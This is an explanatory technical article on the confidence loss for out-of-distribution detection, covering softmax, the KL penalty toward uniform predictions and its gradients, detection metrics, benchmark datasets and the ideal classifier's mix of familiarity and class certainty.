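# The confidence loss: training classifiers toward uniform predictions on unfamiliar inputs

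## Why a classifier can be confident about an input it has never learned

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. A neural network trained on photographs of cats, dogs and horses assigns a new photograph a probability for each of the three animals. It does the same for a photograph of a bicycle, and one of the probabilities may be close to 100%. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) introduced the confidence loss, which is meant to prevent this by adding a penalty during training for confident predictions on inputs from outside the training distribution.

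An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the labelled training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. In most OOD experiments, the OOD inputs belong to none of the classifier's classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, gives a stricter definition, under which the training distribution must put almost no probability wherever the other distribution puts a significant share of its own. A car is OOD in this sense for a classifier of animals. Work on novelty detection and open-set recognition deals with much the same problem, though *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) found that these fields had developed separately.

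The practical worry is that a classifier will be wrong without giving any warning. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical diagnosis model that classifies with high confidence even when it should flag a difficult case for a human.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K real numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K. A larger logit favours its class, but logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum:

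pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and horse are 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The largest, 93.6%, is the classifier's confidence, or maximum softmax probability (MSP).

The softmax formula has no term for "none of these". The probabilities of the K classes always sum to 1, so the confidence is never below 1/K. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 10 from logits of 4, 1 and 0 gives −6, −9 and −10, but the probabilities stay the same because every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels in the division. A bicycle that scores poorly for all three animals can therefore still receive a confidence of 93.6%.

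Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, which the exponential magnifies. Doubling logits of 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 93.6% to 99.7%. A uniform prediction requires all the logits to be equal, and Hendrycks and Gimpel note that softmax classifiers seldom produce one for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

Ordinary training pushes the logits apart. The standard loss, cross-entropy, equals −ln p_y for an example whose correct class is y. If the photograph above shows a cat, the loss is 0.07; if it shows a horse, the loss is 4.07. The loss approaches zero only as p_y approaches 1, so training can always lower it by raising the correct logit further above the others. Training minimizes the average loss over labelled examples, and none of these are bicycles, so the output for a bicycle depends on weights fitted only to cats, dogs and horses. That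 output is often confident. For networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common component, there is a proof that confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away from the data in almost any direction.

### Entropy and KL divergence

The uniform distribution U gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction P spreads its probability:

H(P) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

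It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when P is uniform. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ)

The KL divergence KL(Q ‖ P) is zero if Q and P are identical and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy is H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P), where Q is the target. A labelled example has a target with all its probability on the correct class, so H(Q) is zero and the cross-entropy is −ln p_y.

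For three classes ln K is 1.10, and the quantities look like this for a confident, a hesitant and a uniform prediction:

| Probabilities (cat, dog, horse) | Confidence | H(P) | KL(U ‖ P) | KL(P ‖ U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | 93.6% | 0.27 | 1.30 | 0.82 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 50% | 1.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |

The 1.30 in the first row is the average of three logarithms: ln(0.3333/0.9362) = −1.03 for the cat, ln(0.3333/0.0466) = 1.97 for the dog, and ln(0.3333/0.0171) = 2.97 for the horse, which is the least likely class and contributes the most.

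The confidence loss uses KL(U ‖ P), which grows without limit as the probability of any single class approaches zero. With the distributions reversed, KL(P ‖ U) equals ln K minus the entropy of P, so it can never exceed ln K.

### The threshold detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple way to detect OOD inputs with an existing classifier, without retraining it. The detector accepts an input as in-distribution if the classifier's confidence, its maximum predicted probability, exceeds a threshold, and rejects it otherwise. They also tried using the KL divergence between the prediction and the uniform distribution as the score, and the results closely matched those from the maximum probability.

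One experiment became a standard illustration of the problem. A small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, misread only 1.69% of the test digits. On images of random Gaussian noise, its mean confidence was 91%, higher than its mean of 86% on the digits it misread. On characters from printed typefaces, its mean confidence was 92%.

Even so, the detector separated noise from digits fairly well. A randomly chosen test digit had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. This was possible because most ordinary digits received confidences above 91%. Confidence was therefore a bad estimate of the probability of being right, but still usable for ranking inputs.

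Confidence was worse at separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs when the two were similar. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, on the *Wall Street Journal*. Its mean confidence on words from weblogs was 93%, and it was more confident on a newspaper word than on a weblog word only 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With words from tweets, whose style is further from newswire, it was more confident on the newspaper word 80% of the time.

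A threshold can use only the separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that already exists in the classifier's outputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which widens that separation without retraining the network. It divides the logits by a constant before the softmax and slightly alters each input. Lee and colleagues instead changed the training, so that both the plain threshold and ODIN would have better-separated outputs to work with.

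### How researchers score a detector

A detector accepts many OOD inputs if its threshold is low and rejects many in-distribution inputs if it is high. To compare detectors fairly, researchers often fix one of these error rates and report the other. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is usually the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower values are better.

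Lee and colleagues report the true negative rate (TNR) at a 95% true positive rate, which is the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects at the same threshold. It equals 100% minus FPR95. In one of their baseline tests, a classifier trained on house numbers with ordinary cross-entropy had a TNR of 46.3% on photographs of scenes, so the detector wrongly accepted the other 53.7% (the FPR95).

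AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores above a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, the detector tends to rank OOD inputs above in-distribution ones.

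FPR95 is easy to misread because papers disagree about which inputs count as positive. In the definition above, in-distribution inputs are the positives. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which introduced training on large datasets of real outliers, treats OOD inputs as the positives. Its FPR95 is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. The paper's baseline figure of 34.9% for the image dataset CIFAR-10 therefore means that the detector wrongly flagged about a third of CIFAR-10 images.

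The two versions of FPR95 can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose 95% of in-distribution inputs and 10% of OOD inputs have a confidence above 0.80. The usual FPR95 is then 10%. Suppose also that 95% of OOD inputs and 40% of in-distribution inputs have a confidence below 0.97. Under the 2018 convention, FPR95 is then 40%. Neither number can be calculated from the other, so comparing FPR95 in the Outlier Exposure paper with FPR95 in a paper that uses the usual convention is meaningless. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because swapping the positives and negatives leaves it unchanged.

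Like the 2018 paper, Zhang and colleagues define OOD inputs as the positives in their benchmark. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, a recent variant of Outlier Exposure, give the usual definition. However, they follow the OpenOOD protocol, and their CIFAR AUROC figures match those of Zhang and colleagues to two decimal places for both the MSP baseline and Outlier Exposure. It is therefore uncertain which convention they used for FPR95. This doesn't affect comparisons between methods within a table, but comparing their FPR95 figures with another paper's is risky.

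### The recurring datasets

In a typical experiment, researchers train a classifier on one image collection and use others as OOD inputs. Two of the datasets below come from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Its standard version, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck |
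| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of the same size in 100 classes, none of them shared with CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN | House numbers photographed in the street, in ten classes for the digits 0 to 9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 ImageNet classes, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels |
| LSUN | Photographs of scenes, in ten scene types |
| ImageNet-200 | A 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, for larger-scale tests |

Resizing images can make a detection test too easy. Zhang and colleagues exclude two widely used resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because the images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. A detector can succeed by picking up traces of the resizing, regardless of what the pictures show. Lee and colleagues also shrank LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images to 32 × 32 pixels, so their results on these two sets may have the same problem.

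The choice of OOD dataset also affects how hard the task is. Researchers call inputs that closely resemble the training classes near-OOD and those that do not far-OOD. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD datasets differ from the training data only in what the images show, while far-OOD datasets also look obviously different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD. A pickup truck from CIFAR-100, for example, belongs to no CIFAR-10 class but looks much like the images in its truck class. Their far-OOD group consists of MNIST, SVHN, a set of textures and a set of scenes.

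A change in appearance alone does not make an input OOD in this sense. Blurring a photograph of a dog, or replacing it with a drawing, does not change the correct class, so a good detector should still accept the input. Researchers call this kind of change covariate shift.

ImageNet has hundreds of varied classes, so similarity of meaning no longer clearly separates near-OOD from far-OOD test sets. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still follows this practice. However, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, as near-OOD for ImageNet, while OpenOOD v1.5 lists it as far-OOD. Near-OOD averages are comparable between papers only if the papers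 use the same test sets.

Zhang and colleagues applied the threshold detector to standard networks trained with cross-entropy alone, and their results give a baseline for later methods. The detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 88.0% for near-OOD inputs and 90.7% for far-OOD inputs. On ImageNet-200 it was 83.3% and 90.1%, respectively. On CIFAR-100 the detector did better on near-OOD inputs (80.3%) than on far-OOD inputs (77.8%), so inputs that look very different from the training data are not always easier to detect.

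## How the uniform penalty changes logits and probabilities

The confidence loss adds one term to ordinary cross-entropy training. Lee and colleagues choose the network's weights θ to minimize

L(θ) = E_in[−ln P_θ(y | x)] + β · E_out[KL(U ‖ P_θ(· | x))]

P_θ(· | x) denotes the K probabilities that the network assigns to input x. E_in is an average over labelled training examples, each with its correct class y, so the first term is the usual cross-entropy. E_out is an average over outliers, the OOD inputs used in training, and the second term is the uniform penalty. Outliers need no labels because they all have the same target, the uniform distribution.

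Each training step takes a batch of labelled examples and a batch of outliers, computes the two averages, and adjusts the weights to lower the combined loss. The network keeps its K outputs, and the threshold detector works as before. Lee and colleagues call a uniform prediction "zero confidence", although its largest probability is still 1/K.

β sets how much the outliers count, and β = 0 is ordinary training. Lee and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and chose among them using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, so they tuned β on the same kinds of input they tested on. Hendrycks and colleagues chose their weight, λ, using kinds of OOD input that were not in their tests, and settled on 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. Because of this difference in tuning, they consider their results not directly comparable with those of Lee and colleagues.

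### KL divergence or cross-entropy

Some papers write the penalty as a KL divergence and others as a cross-entropy. Since U gives each class 1/K, the definition of the KL divergence expands to

KL(U ‖ P) = Σₖ (1/K) ln((1/K) / pₖ) = −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ − ln K

The expression −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ is the cross-entropy from U to P. It exceeds the KL divergence from U to P by ln K, which does not depend on the weights, so the two losses have the same gradients and train the same classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues use the cross-entropy version and credit it to Lee and colleagues.

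The constant ln K appears in training logs. With 100 classes it is 4.61, so a classifier that predicts perfectly uniform probabilities on outliers has a cross-entropy of 4.61 and a KL divergence of 0.

### The gradient

The gradient of a loss with respect to a logit is the rate at which the loss changes as that logit rises. Training by gradient descent moves in the opposite direction. To find the gradient of the uniform penalty, replace each ln pₖ by zₖ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which follows from the softmax formula:

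KL(U ‖ P) = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − (1/K) Σₖ zₖ − ln K

The derivative of the first part with respect to zₖ is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pₖ. The derivative of the second part is −1/K, and the constant contributes nothing. The gradient for logit k is therefore

pₖ − 1/K

With K classes, gradient descent on the penalty lowers the logit of any class whose probability is above 1/K and raises the logit of any class whose probability is below 1/K. The gradients with respect to the K logits sum to zero, so a step taken directly on the logits changes the differences between them but not their average.

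Take the bicycle from the earlier example, with logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse. Subtracting 1/3 from its probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 gives gradients of 0.603, −0.287 and −0.316. A step of size 1 subtracts these from the logits, which become 3.40, 1.29 and 0.32. The new probabilities are 0.857, 0.104 and 0.039. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Steps taken | Logits | Probabilities (cat, dog, horse) | Penalty |
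|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | 1.30 |
| 1 | 3.40, 1.29, 0.32 | 85.7%, 10.4%, 3.9% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 2.87, 1.52, 0.61 | 73.5%, 18.9%, 7.6% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2.47, 1.66, 0.87 | 60.8%, 27.0%, 12.2% | 0.20 |

The logits move most in the first step, but confidence falls by only 8 points, compared with 12 or 13 in each of the next two. The cat's logit starts so far above the others that a drop of 0.6 lowers its probability only slightly.

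Wan and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. After a small enough step of size η, the gap between any two logits i and j changes from zᵢ − zⱼ to zᵢ − zⱼ − η(pᵢ − pⱼ). The class with the larger logit also has the larger probability, so every gap shrinks. The gap between dog and horse shrinks too, and Wan and colleagues object that the penalty therefore erases information about which classes an outlier resembles.

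When a classifier with many classes is confident, the penalty lowers the top logit far more than it raises any other. If a classifier with 100 classes puts nearly all its probability on one of them, the penalty's gradient is about 0.99 for that class's logit and −0.01 for each of the others.

### From logits to weights

A real training step changes the network's weights, and the logits move as a result. In the last layer, logit k is usually the dot product of a weight vector wₖ with the network's features F, the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input, plus a constant called a bias. By the chain rule, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the features is

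Σₖ (pₖ − 1/K) wₖ

If the network classifies an image of a bicycle as a cat, gradient descent moves the image's features away from the weight vector for the cat class and towards the average of all the class weight vectors. The earlier layers learn to produce less of the features that raised the bicycle's cat score.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, studied a loss of the same form, which they call the entropic open-set loss. It applies cross-entropy to labelled inputs and −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ to outliers, with no separate β. They prove that the outlier term is smallest when all K probabilities are equal. If the last layer has no biases, shrinking the features to zero makes the probabilities equal, because every logit is then zero. Features at right angles to all the weight vectors also give logits of zero.

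Their measurements suggest that networks do shrink the features. They trained a small network on MNIST digits, with handwritten letters as outliers, and tested it on inputs from neither set. On these unfamiliar inputs, the average length of its feature vectors was 1.5, compared with 32.3 for a network trained on digits alone. The average entropy of its predictions was 1.98, compared with 0.32 for the other network; the maximum for ten classes is 2.30. On digits, the average length also fell, from 94.9 to 50.1, but the entropy stayed very low, at 0.05.

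### Outliers against labelled examples

Both terms of the loss update the same weights, so the relative size of their gradients matters. For a labelled example, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to logit k is pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A photograph of a cat with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has gradients of −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017. The bicycle with the same logits has gradients of 0.603, −0.287 and −0.316. With β = 1, the bicycle's gradient for the cat logit is more than nine times as large as the cat photograph's and has the opposite sign.

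Penalizing confident predictions more heavily is useful if the classifier already recognizes cats and still has to learn to be uncertain about bicycles. It is less useful if some of the outliers are really cats. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) addresses outlier sets that contain stray in-distribution images. It points out that these images tend to have confident predictions, so they receive a larger penalty than most true outliers. The method replaces the logarithm in the penalty with a polynomial to limit their influence.

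When a method makes outliers by altering training images, an altered image may still be an ordinary member of its class early in training. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) argues that the gradient from labelled data should dominate at that stage. Later, as the network grows confident about everything, this gradient shrinks and the outlier gradient can overtake it. The paper proposes reducing the network's overconfidence in general, which keeps the two gradients in balance.

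### The reverse direction

One could also push predictions towards uniform by minimizing KL(P ‖ U). This is the same as maximizing the entropy of the prediction. Both divergences have their minimum at the same place, but their gradients differ. For KL(P ‖ U), the gradient for logit k is

pₖ (ln pₖ + H(P))

*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the general formulas for both directions, and these are the special cases with a uniform reference. The two gradients differ in the factor pₖ, so a class with almost no probability has almost no gradient under KL(P ‖ U), however far it is below 1/K. Because the gradients sum to zero across classes, the gradient for the leading class also approaches zero.

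| Probabilities | Gradient of KL(U ‖ P) | Gradient of KL(P ‖ U) |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.167, −0.033, −0.133 | 0.168, −0.052, −0.116 |
| 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% (logits 4, 1, 0) | 0.603, −0.287, −0.316 | 0.195, −0.130, −0.065 |
| 99.99%, 0.005%, 0.005% (logits 10, 0, 0) | 0.667, −0.333, −0.333 | 0.0009, −0.0005, −0.0005 |

KL(U ‖ P) and KL(P ‖ U) have nearly the same effect on the logits for the hesitant prediction. For the bicycle, KL(U ‖ P) has about three times as much effect on the cat logit as KL(P ‖ U). It also raises the logit of horse, the least likely class, the most, whereas KL(P ‖ U) raises the dog logit more than the horse logit. One step of size 1 lowers the classifier's confidence on the bicycle to 85.7% under KL(U ‖ P) and 91.5% under KL(P ‖ U).

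At logits of 10, 0 and 0, the gradient of KL(U ‖ P) is more than 700 times as large as that of KL(P ‖ U). A single step on KL(U ‖ P) reduces the gap between the leading logit and the others from 10 to 9. At the same step size, KL(P ‖ U) needs nearly 500 steps to achieve the same reduction. With three classes and equal runners-up, the gradient of KL(P ‖ U) on the leading logit is largest at a confidence of about 77%. Above that, the gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident about an outlier.

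KL(U ‖ P), by contrast, still gives a strong correction when the classifier is very confident on an outlier. The penalty is unbounded, but its gradient on a logit never exceeds 1 − 1/K, which limits the size of the correction. At logits of 10, 0 and 0, the penalty is 5.57, and each further unit on the leading logit adds about two thirds.

This choice matters most when training starts from a finished classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues take a network trained on labelled data and fine-tune it with outliers, for ten passes through the data in most of their image experiments. When fine-tuning begins, the network may already have confidences close to 100% on some outliers, and these would be the slowest to change under KL(P ‖ U). The choice matters less at first for a freshly initialized network, because its logits are usually close together and the penalty only has to keep them that way. Hendrycks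 and colleagues found that training from scratch with outliers can work even better than fine-tuning.

The step counts above are not estimates of training time, because Lee and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient for each weight and can make up for a gradient that is small everywhere. Adam can't restore the balance within a batch, where gradients from outliers the classifier is less confident about would still outweigh those from outliers it is very confident about.

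The same contrast appears in reinforcement learning, where a program chooses among actions. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes entropy as "far less aggressive in penalizing small probabilities" than the KL divergence from the uniform distribution. The paper's proof that one training method converges at a polynomial rate relies on the KL divergence's stronger penalty, and the paper leaves open whether the entropy version could match that rate. Although the setting is different, the mathematical point applies directly to outliers.

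### Random labels have the same average effect

Giving outliers random labels produces the same average gradient as the uniform penalty. Each time an outlier comes up in training, its label is drawn uniformly from the K classes, so the bicycle might be labeled a cat one time and a horse the next. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − 1 if k is the drawn class and pₖ otherwise. Each class is drawn with probability 1/K, so the average gradient is pₖ − 1/K.

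With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the three possible labels give:

| Label drawn | Cross-entropy | Gradient (cat, dog, horse) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.07 | −0.064, 0.047, 0.017 |
| Dog | 3.07 | 0.936, −0.953, 0.017 |
| Horse | 4.07 | 0.936, 0.047, −0.983 |
| Average | 2.40 | 0.603, −0.287, −0.316 |

The average loss of 2.40 is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution, and subtracting ln 3 gives the penalty of 1.30. When the class is drawn uniformly at random, a classifier does best by giving every class the same probability.

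Random labels are equivalent to uniform targets only on average. A single random label can push the logits in the wrong direction, as "cat" does here, so the training signal is noisier. The labels must also be redrawn each time an input is used. If the bicycle kept the label "horse" throughout training, the network could lower its loss by memorizing that label and predicting it confidently. Wan and colleagues tried random labels on outliers and got detection results broadly similar to those with uniform targets.

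### Where the idea came from

Lee and colleagues cite two earlier 2017 papers that minimized a similar KL term for other purposes. Both applied it to labelled training data, so neither needed separate outlier data.

In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) used a confidence penalty to reduce classifiers' mistakes on new examples of familiar classes. The penalty subtracts β · H(P) from the cross-entropy on each labelled example, so it uses the KL(P ‖ U) direction. It reduced one network's test error on CIFAR-10 from 7.04% to 6.77%, and reduced error on MNIST from 1.28% to 1.17%.

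The fading gradient of KL(P ‖ U) is much less of a problem on confident, correctly labelled examples, because the gradient of cross-entropy fades there too. If the wrong classes have equal logits and the penalty has weight β, the two gradients cancel when the correct logit is about 1/β above the others. The penalty can therefore stop the gap from growing forever, even with a tiny gradient. The fading matters more on an outlier, where there is no cross-entropy term and the aim is to close the gap altogether.

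Pereyra and colleagues compared their penalty with label smoothing, an older technique that mixes a little of the uniform distribution into each label. With three classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for a cat is 93.3% cat, 3.3% dog and 3.3% horse instead of 100% cat. They point out that this amounts to adding KL(U ‖ P) to the loss on labelled examples, and that reversing the divergence gives their confidence penalty. Label smoothing had errors of 6.89% and 1.23% on the two image datasets, slightly worse than the confidence penalty, but it did slightly better in speech recognition. The uniform penalty on outliers is equivalent to label smoothing with a smoothing of 1, which makes the target completely uniform.

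The closest precursor, *Confident Multiple Choice Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2017), came from an overlapping group of researchers. It studies ensembles, sets of networks whose predictions are averaged. In multiple choice learning, each example trains only the network that already does best on it, so the networks become specialists. But a specialist in cats and dogs is just as confident about ships. With five small networks on CIFAR-10, averaging the specialists' predictions gave an error of 60.4%, compared with 15.3% for five networks trained independently.

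To address this, Lee, Hwang and colleagues added β · KL(U ‖ P) for every network that did not receive the example. This is the uniform penalty, with the other specialists' images as outliers. It lowered the error to 15.7%, and sharing some features between the networks lowered it further to 14.8%. They also replaced the exact penalty with random labels, which reduced the computation. The error hardly changed, but the share of images that all five networks got wrong fell from 5.1% to 3.3%, so the random labels seem to have done no harm.

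Lee, Hwang and colleagues also tested the networks, which had been trained only on CIFAR-10 images, on SVHN house numbers. The networks trained with the penalty made high-entropy predictions, while those trained independently or by ordinary multiple choice learning were overconfident. The researchers found this "somewhat surprising" given the training data.

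## What the fully trained classifier predicts

The random-label version of the penalty suggests what a perfectly trained classifier would predict. Suppose a picture might be either a labelled training example or an outlier. A training example's label depends on what the picture shows, while an outlier's label is drawn at random from the K classes. The best prediction averages the label probabilities in these two cases, weighted by how likely each case is for that picture.

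Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that the confidence loss leads to exactly this average. The classifier with the lowest possible expected loss predicts

P*(y | x) = p(i | x) · p(y | x, i) + (1 − p(i | x)) / K

The term p(i | x) is the probability that the input x is in-distribution rather than an outlier, and p(y | x, i) is the probability of class y if x is in-distribution. The formula gives the ordinary class probabilities when x is certainly in-distribution, and 1/K for every class when x is certainly an outlier.

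With ten classes, an input might have a probability p(i | x) = 0.8 of being in-distribution and, if it is, a probability of 0.9 of belonging to its most likely class. The ideal confidence is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2/10 = 0.74. Without the penalty, it would be 0.9.

### Minimizing the loss at a single input

Let p(x | i) be the density of the labelled training data at x, meaning how common inputs like x are there, and let p(x | o) be the density of the outliers. Write q₁ to q_K for the probabilities that the classifier assigns to x. With the penalty in its cross-entropy form, x contributes this much to the expected loss:

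−p(x | i) Σₖ p(k | x, i) ln qₖ − β p(x | o) Σₖ (1/K) ln qₖ

A classifier that can represent any function can choose these probabilities separately for every input, so it minimizes the total loss by minimizing this expression at each x. Dividing by p(x | i) + β p(x | o), which does not depend on the classifier, leaves

−Σₖ tₖ ln qₖ, with tₖ = w · p(k | x, i) + (1 − w)/K and w = p(x | i) / (p(x | i) + β p(x | o))

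The numbers t₁ to t_K sum to 1, so this is an ordinary cross-entropy with t as the target. It equals H(t) + KL(t ‖ q), which is smallest when q = t. Bitterwolf and colleagues reach the same answer with Lagrange multipliers.

It remains to show that w is p(i | x). Let p(i) and p(o) be the overall shares of in-distribution inputs and outliers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is an outlier are

(1 − p(i | x)) / p(i | x) = [p(o) / p(i)] · [p(x | o) / p(x | i)]

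The definition of w gives (1 − w)/w = β · p(x | o)/p(x | i), so w equals p(i | x) when β = p(o)/p(i).

The weight β therefore acts as an assumed ratio of outliers to normal inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images, which corresponds to one outlier for every two normal inputs. The number of outliers in a training batch does not change this ratio, as long as the loss averages over them. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 256 outliers for every 128 labelled images, but their weight of 1 still corresponds to equal numbers of outliers and normal inputs.

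Suppose inputs like x are four times as common in the training data as among the outliers. With β = 1, p(i | x) is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, as in the example above, and the confidence is 74%. With β = 0.5, p(i | x) rises to 0.89 and the confidence to 81%. With β = 2, p(i | x) is 0.67 and the confidence is 63%.

### Confidence mixes familiarity with class certainty

Let m(x) be the probability of the most likely class if x is in-distribution. The ideal confidence is then

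1/K + p(i | x) · (m(x) − 1/K)

The penalty scales every class probability by the same factor and adds the same constant, so in this ideal setting it does not change which class comes first or reduce accuracy. But confidence now depends on both how familiar the input is and how clear its class is, so a detector that uses a threshold on confidence can't distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one whose class is unclear.

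This can put inputs in the wrong order, with a less familiar input getting higher confidence than a more familiar one. For example, suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier receives a typical photograph of an animal that could equally well be a cat or a dog, with p(i | x) = 0.9 and m(x) = 0.5. Its ideal confidence is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. The classifier also receives a picture of a pickup truck, which belongs to none of its classes and has p(i | x) = 0.5. If this picture were in-distribution, it would certainly be a truck, so m(x) = 1 and the ideal confidence is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55.

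The order can also depend on β:

| β | Confidence for the cat-or-dog photograph | Confidence for the pickup truck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 70% |
| 1 | 46% | 55% |
| 2 | 43% | 40% |

A larger β gives familiarity more influence on the ranking. As β approaches zero, p(i | x) approaches 1 for both pictures, and their ranking by confidence depends only on class certainty. A detector that scored inputs by p(i | x) instead of confidence would rank them the same way for every positive β.

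Bitterwolf and colleagues varied the weight of the confidence loss in Outlier Exposure from 0.1 to 2, using OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, as outliers. They measured the average FPR95 over several other OOD datasets, with in-distribution inputs as the positives. The average FPR95 stayed between 14% and 17% for CIFAR-10 classifiers. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, it fell from 52% at a weight of 0.1 to 35% at 1 and 33% at 2, while accuracy stayed close to 77%.

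The formula predicts some difference of this kind, since CIFAR-100 classifiers are less certain about classes and so depend more on the familiarity term. But most of the improvement came on two kinds of synthetic noise, which resemble neither CIFAR-100 nor OpenImages. A weak penalty may have left these networks further from the ideal solution.

Confidence also leaves out information in the rest of the prediction. If x cannot belong to some class, the ideal classifier still gives that class a probability of (1 − p(i | x))/K. In the example with β = 1, an impossible class gets 1% for the cat-or-dog photograph and 5% for the pickup truck, which shows that the truck is less familiar. This only works if at least one class is impossible.

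Confidence can still be a useful score when the OOD inputs at test time come from a different distribution than the training outliers. An estimate of p(i | x) learned from the outliers may then be wrong, and class certainty can provide a second signal. If the two distributions are the same, p(i | x) is the best possible score, and confidence can at best match it.

### The coin and the poker chip

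Bitterwolf and colleagues describe an imaginary task in which confidence fails even with perfect training. Given a photograph of one side of a one-euro coin, a classifier has to name the country that issued the coin. Each country has its own design on one side, but the other side is the same everywhere. The training set has the same number of photographs for every country, with half showing each side. The outliers are photographs of poker chips.

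The ideal classifier is fully confident when it sees a coin's national side, because that side identifies the country. The common side doesn't identify the country, so the classifier gives each of the K countries a probability of 1/K. It makes the same prediction for a poker chip, because that is the chip's training target. With 20 countries, the classifier's confidence is 5% for both a poker chip and an ordinary coin showing its common side.

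Even during training, the loss can be the same for both. If every country contributes the same photographs of the common side, each one appears once with every label. Its average cross-entropy then equals the cross-entropy from a uniform target, just as with random labels on outliers.

If half of the test photographs of coins show the common side, the ideal classifier has an AUROC of only 75% for separating coins from chips. The national sides all score above the chips, but the common sides tie with the chips, and AUROC counts a tie as half. Its FPR95 is 100%, because accepting 95% of the coins means accepting inputs with a confidence of 1/K, which includes every chip. Scoring by p(i | x), as a classifier with a reject class can, would separate coins from chips perfectly.

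In this example, the paper's appendix mistakenly gives the chip p(i | x) = 1 and a score of 1. For the argument to work, p(i | x) must be 0, which gives a score of 1/K.

### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

The coin's class is ambiguous, while the chip is unfamiliar. Researchers often call ambiguity aleatoric or data uncertainty, and count unfamiliarity as a form of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The two require different responses. Someone with an ambiguous coin photograph could turn the coin over, but turning over a chip would not help.

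Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, recall a long-standing criticism of using a uniform distribution to represent ignorance, which is that the distribution cannot distinguish not knowing the odds from knowing that they are equal. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times and someone who has never seen it may both say that heads has a probability of 50%, but only the first has evidence for it.

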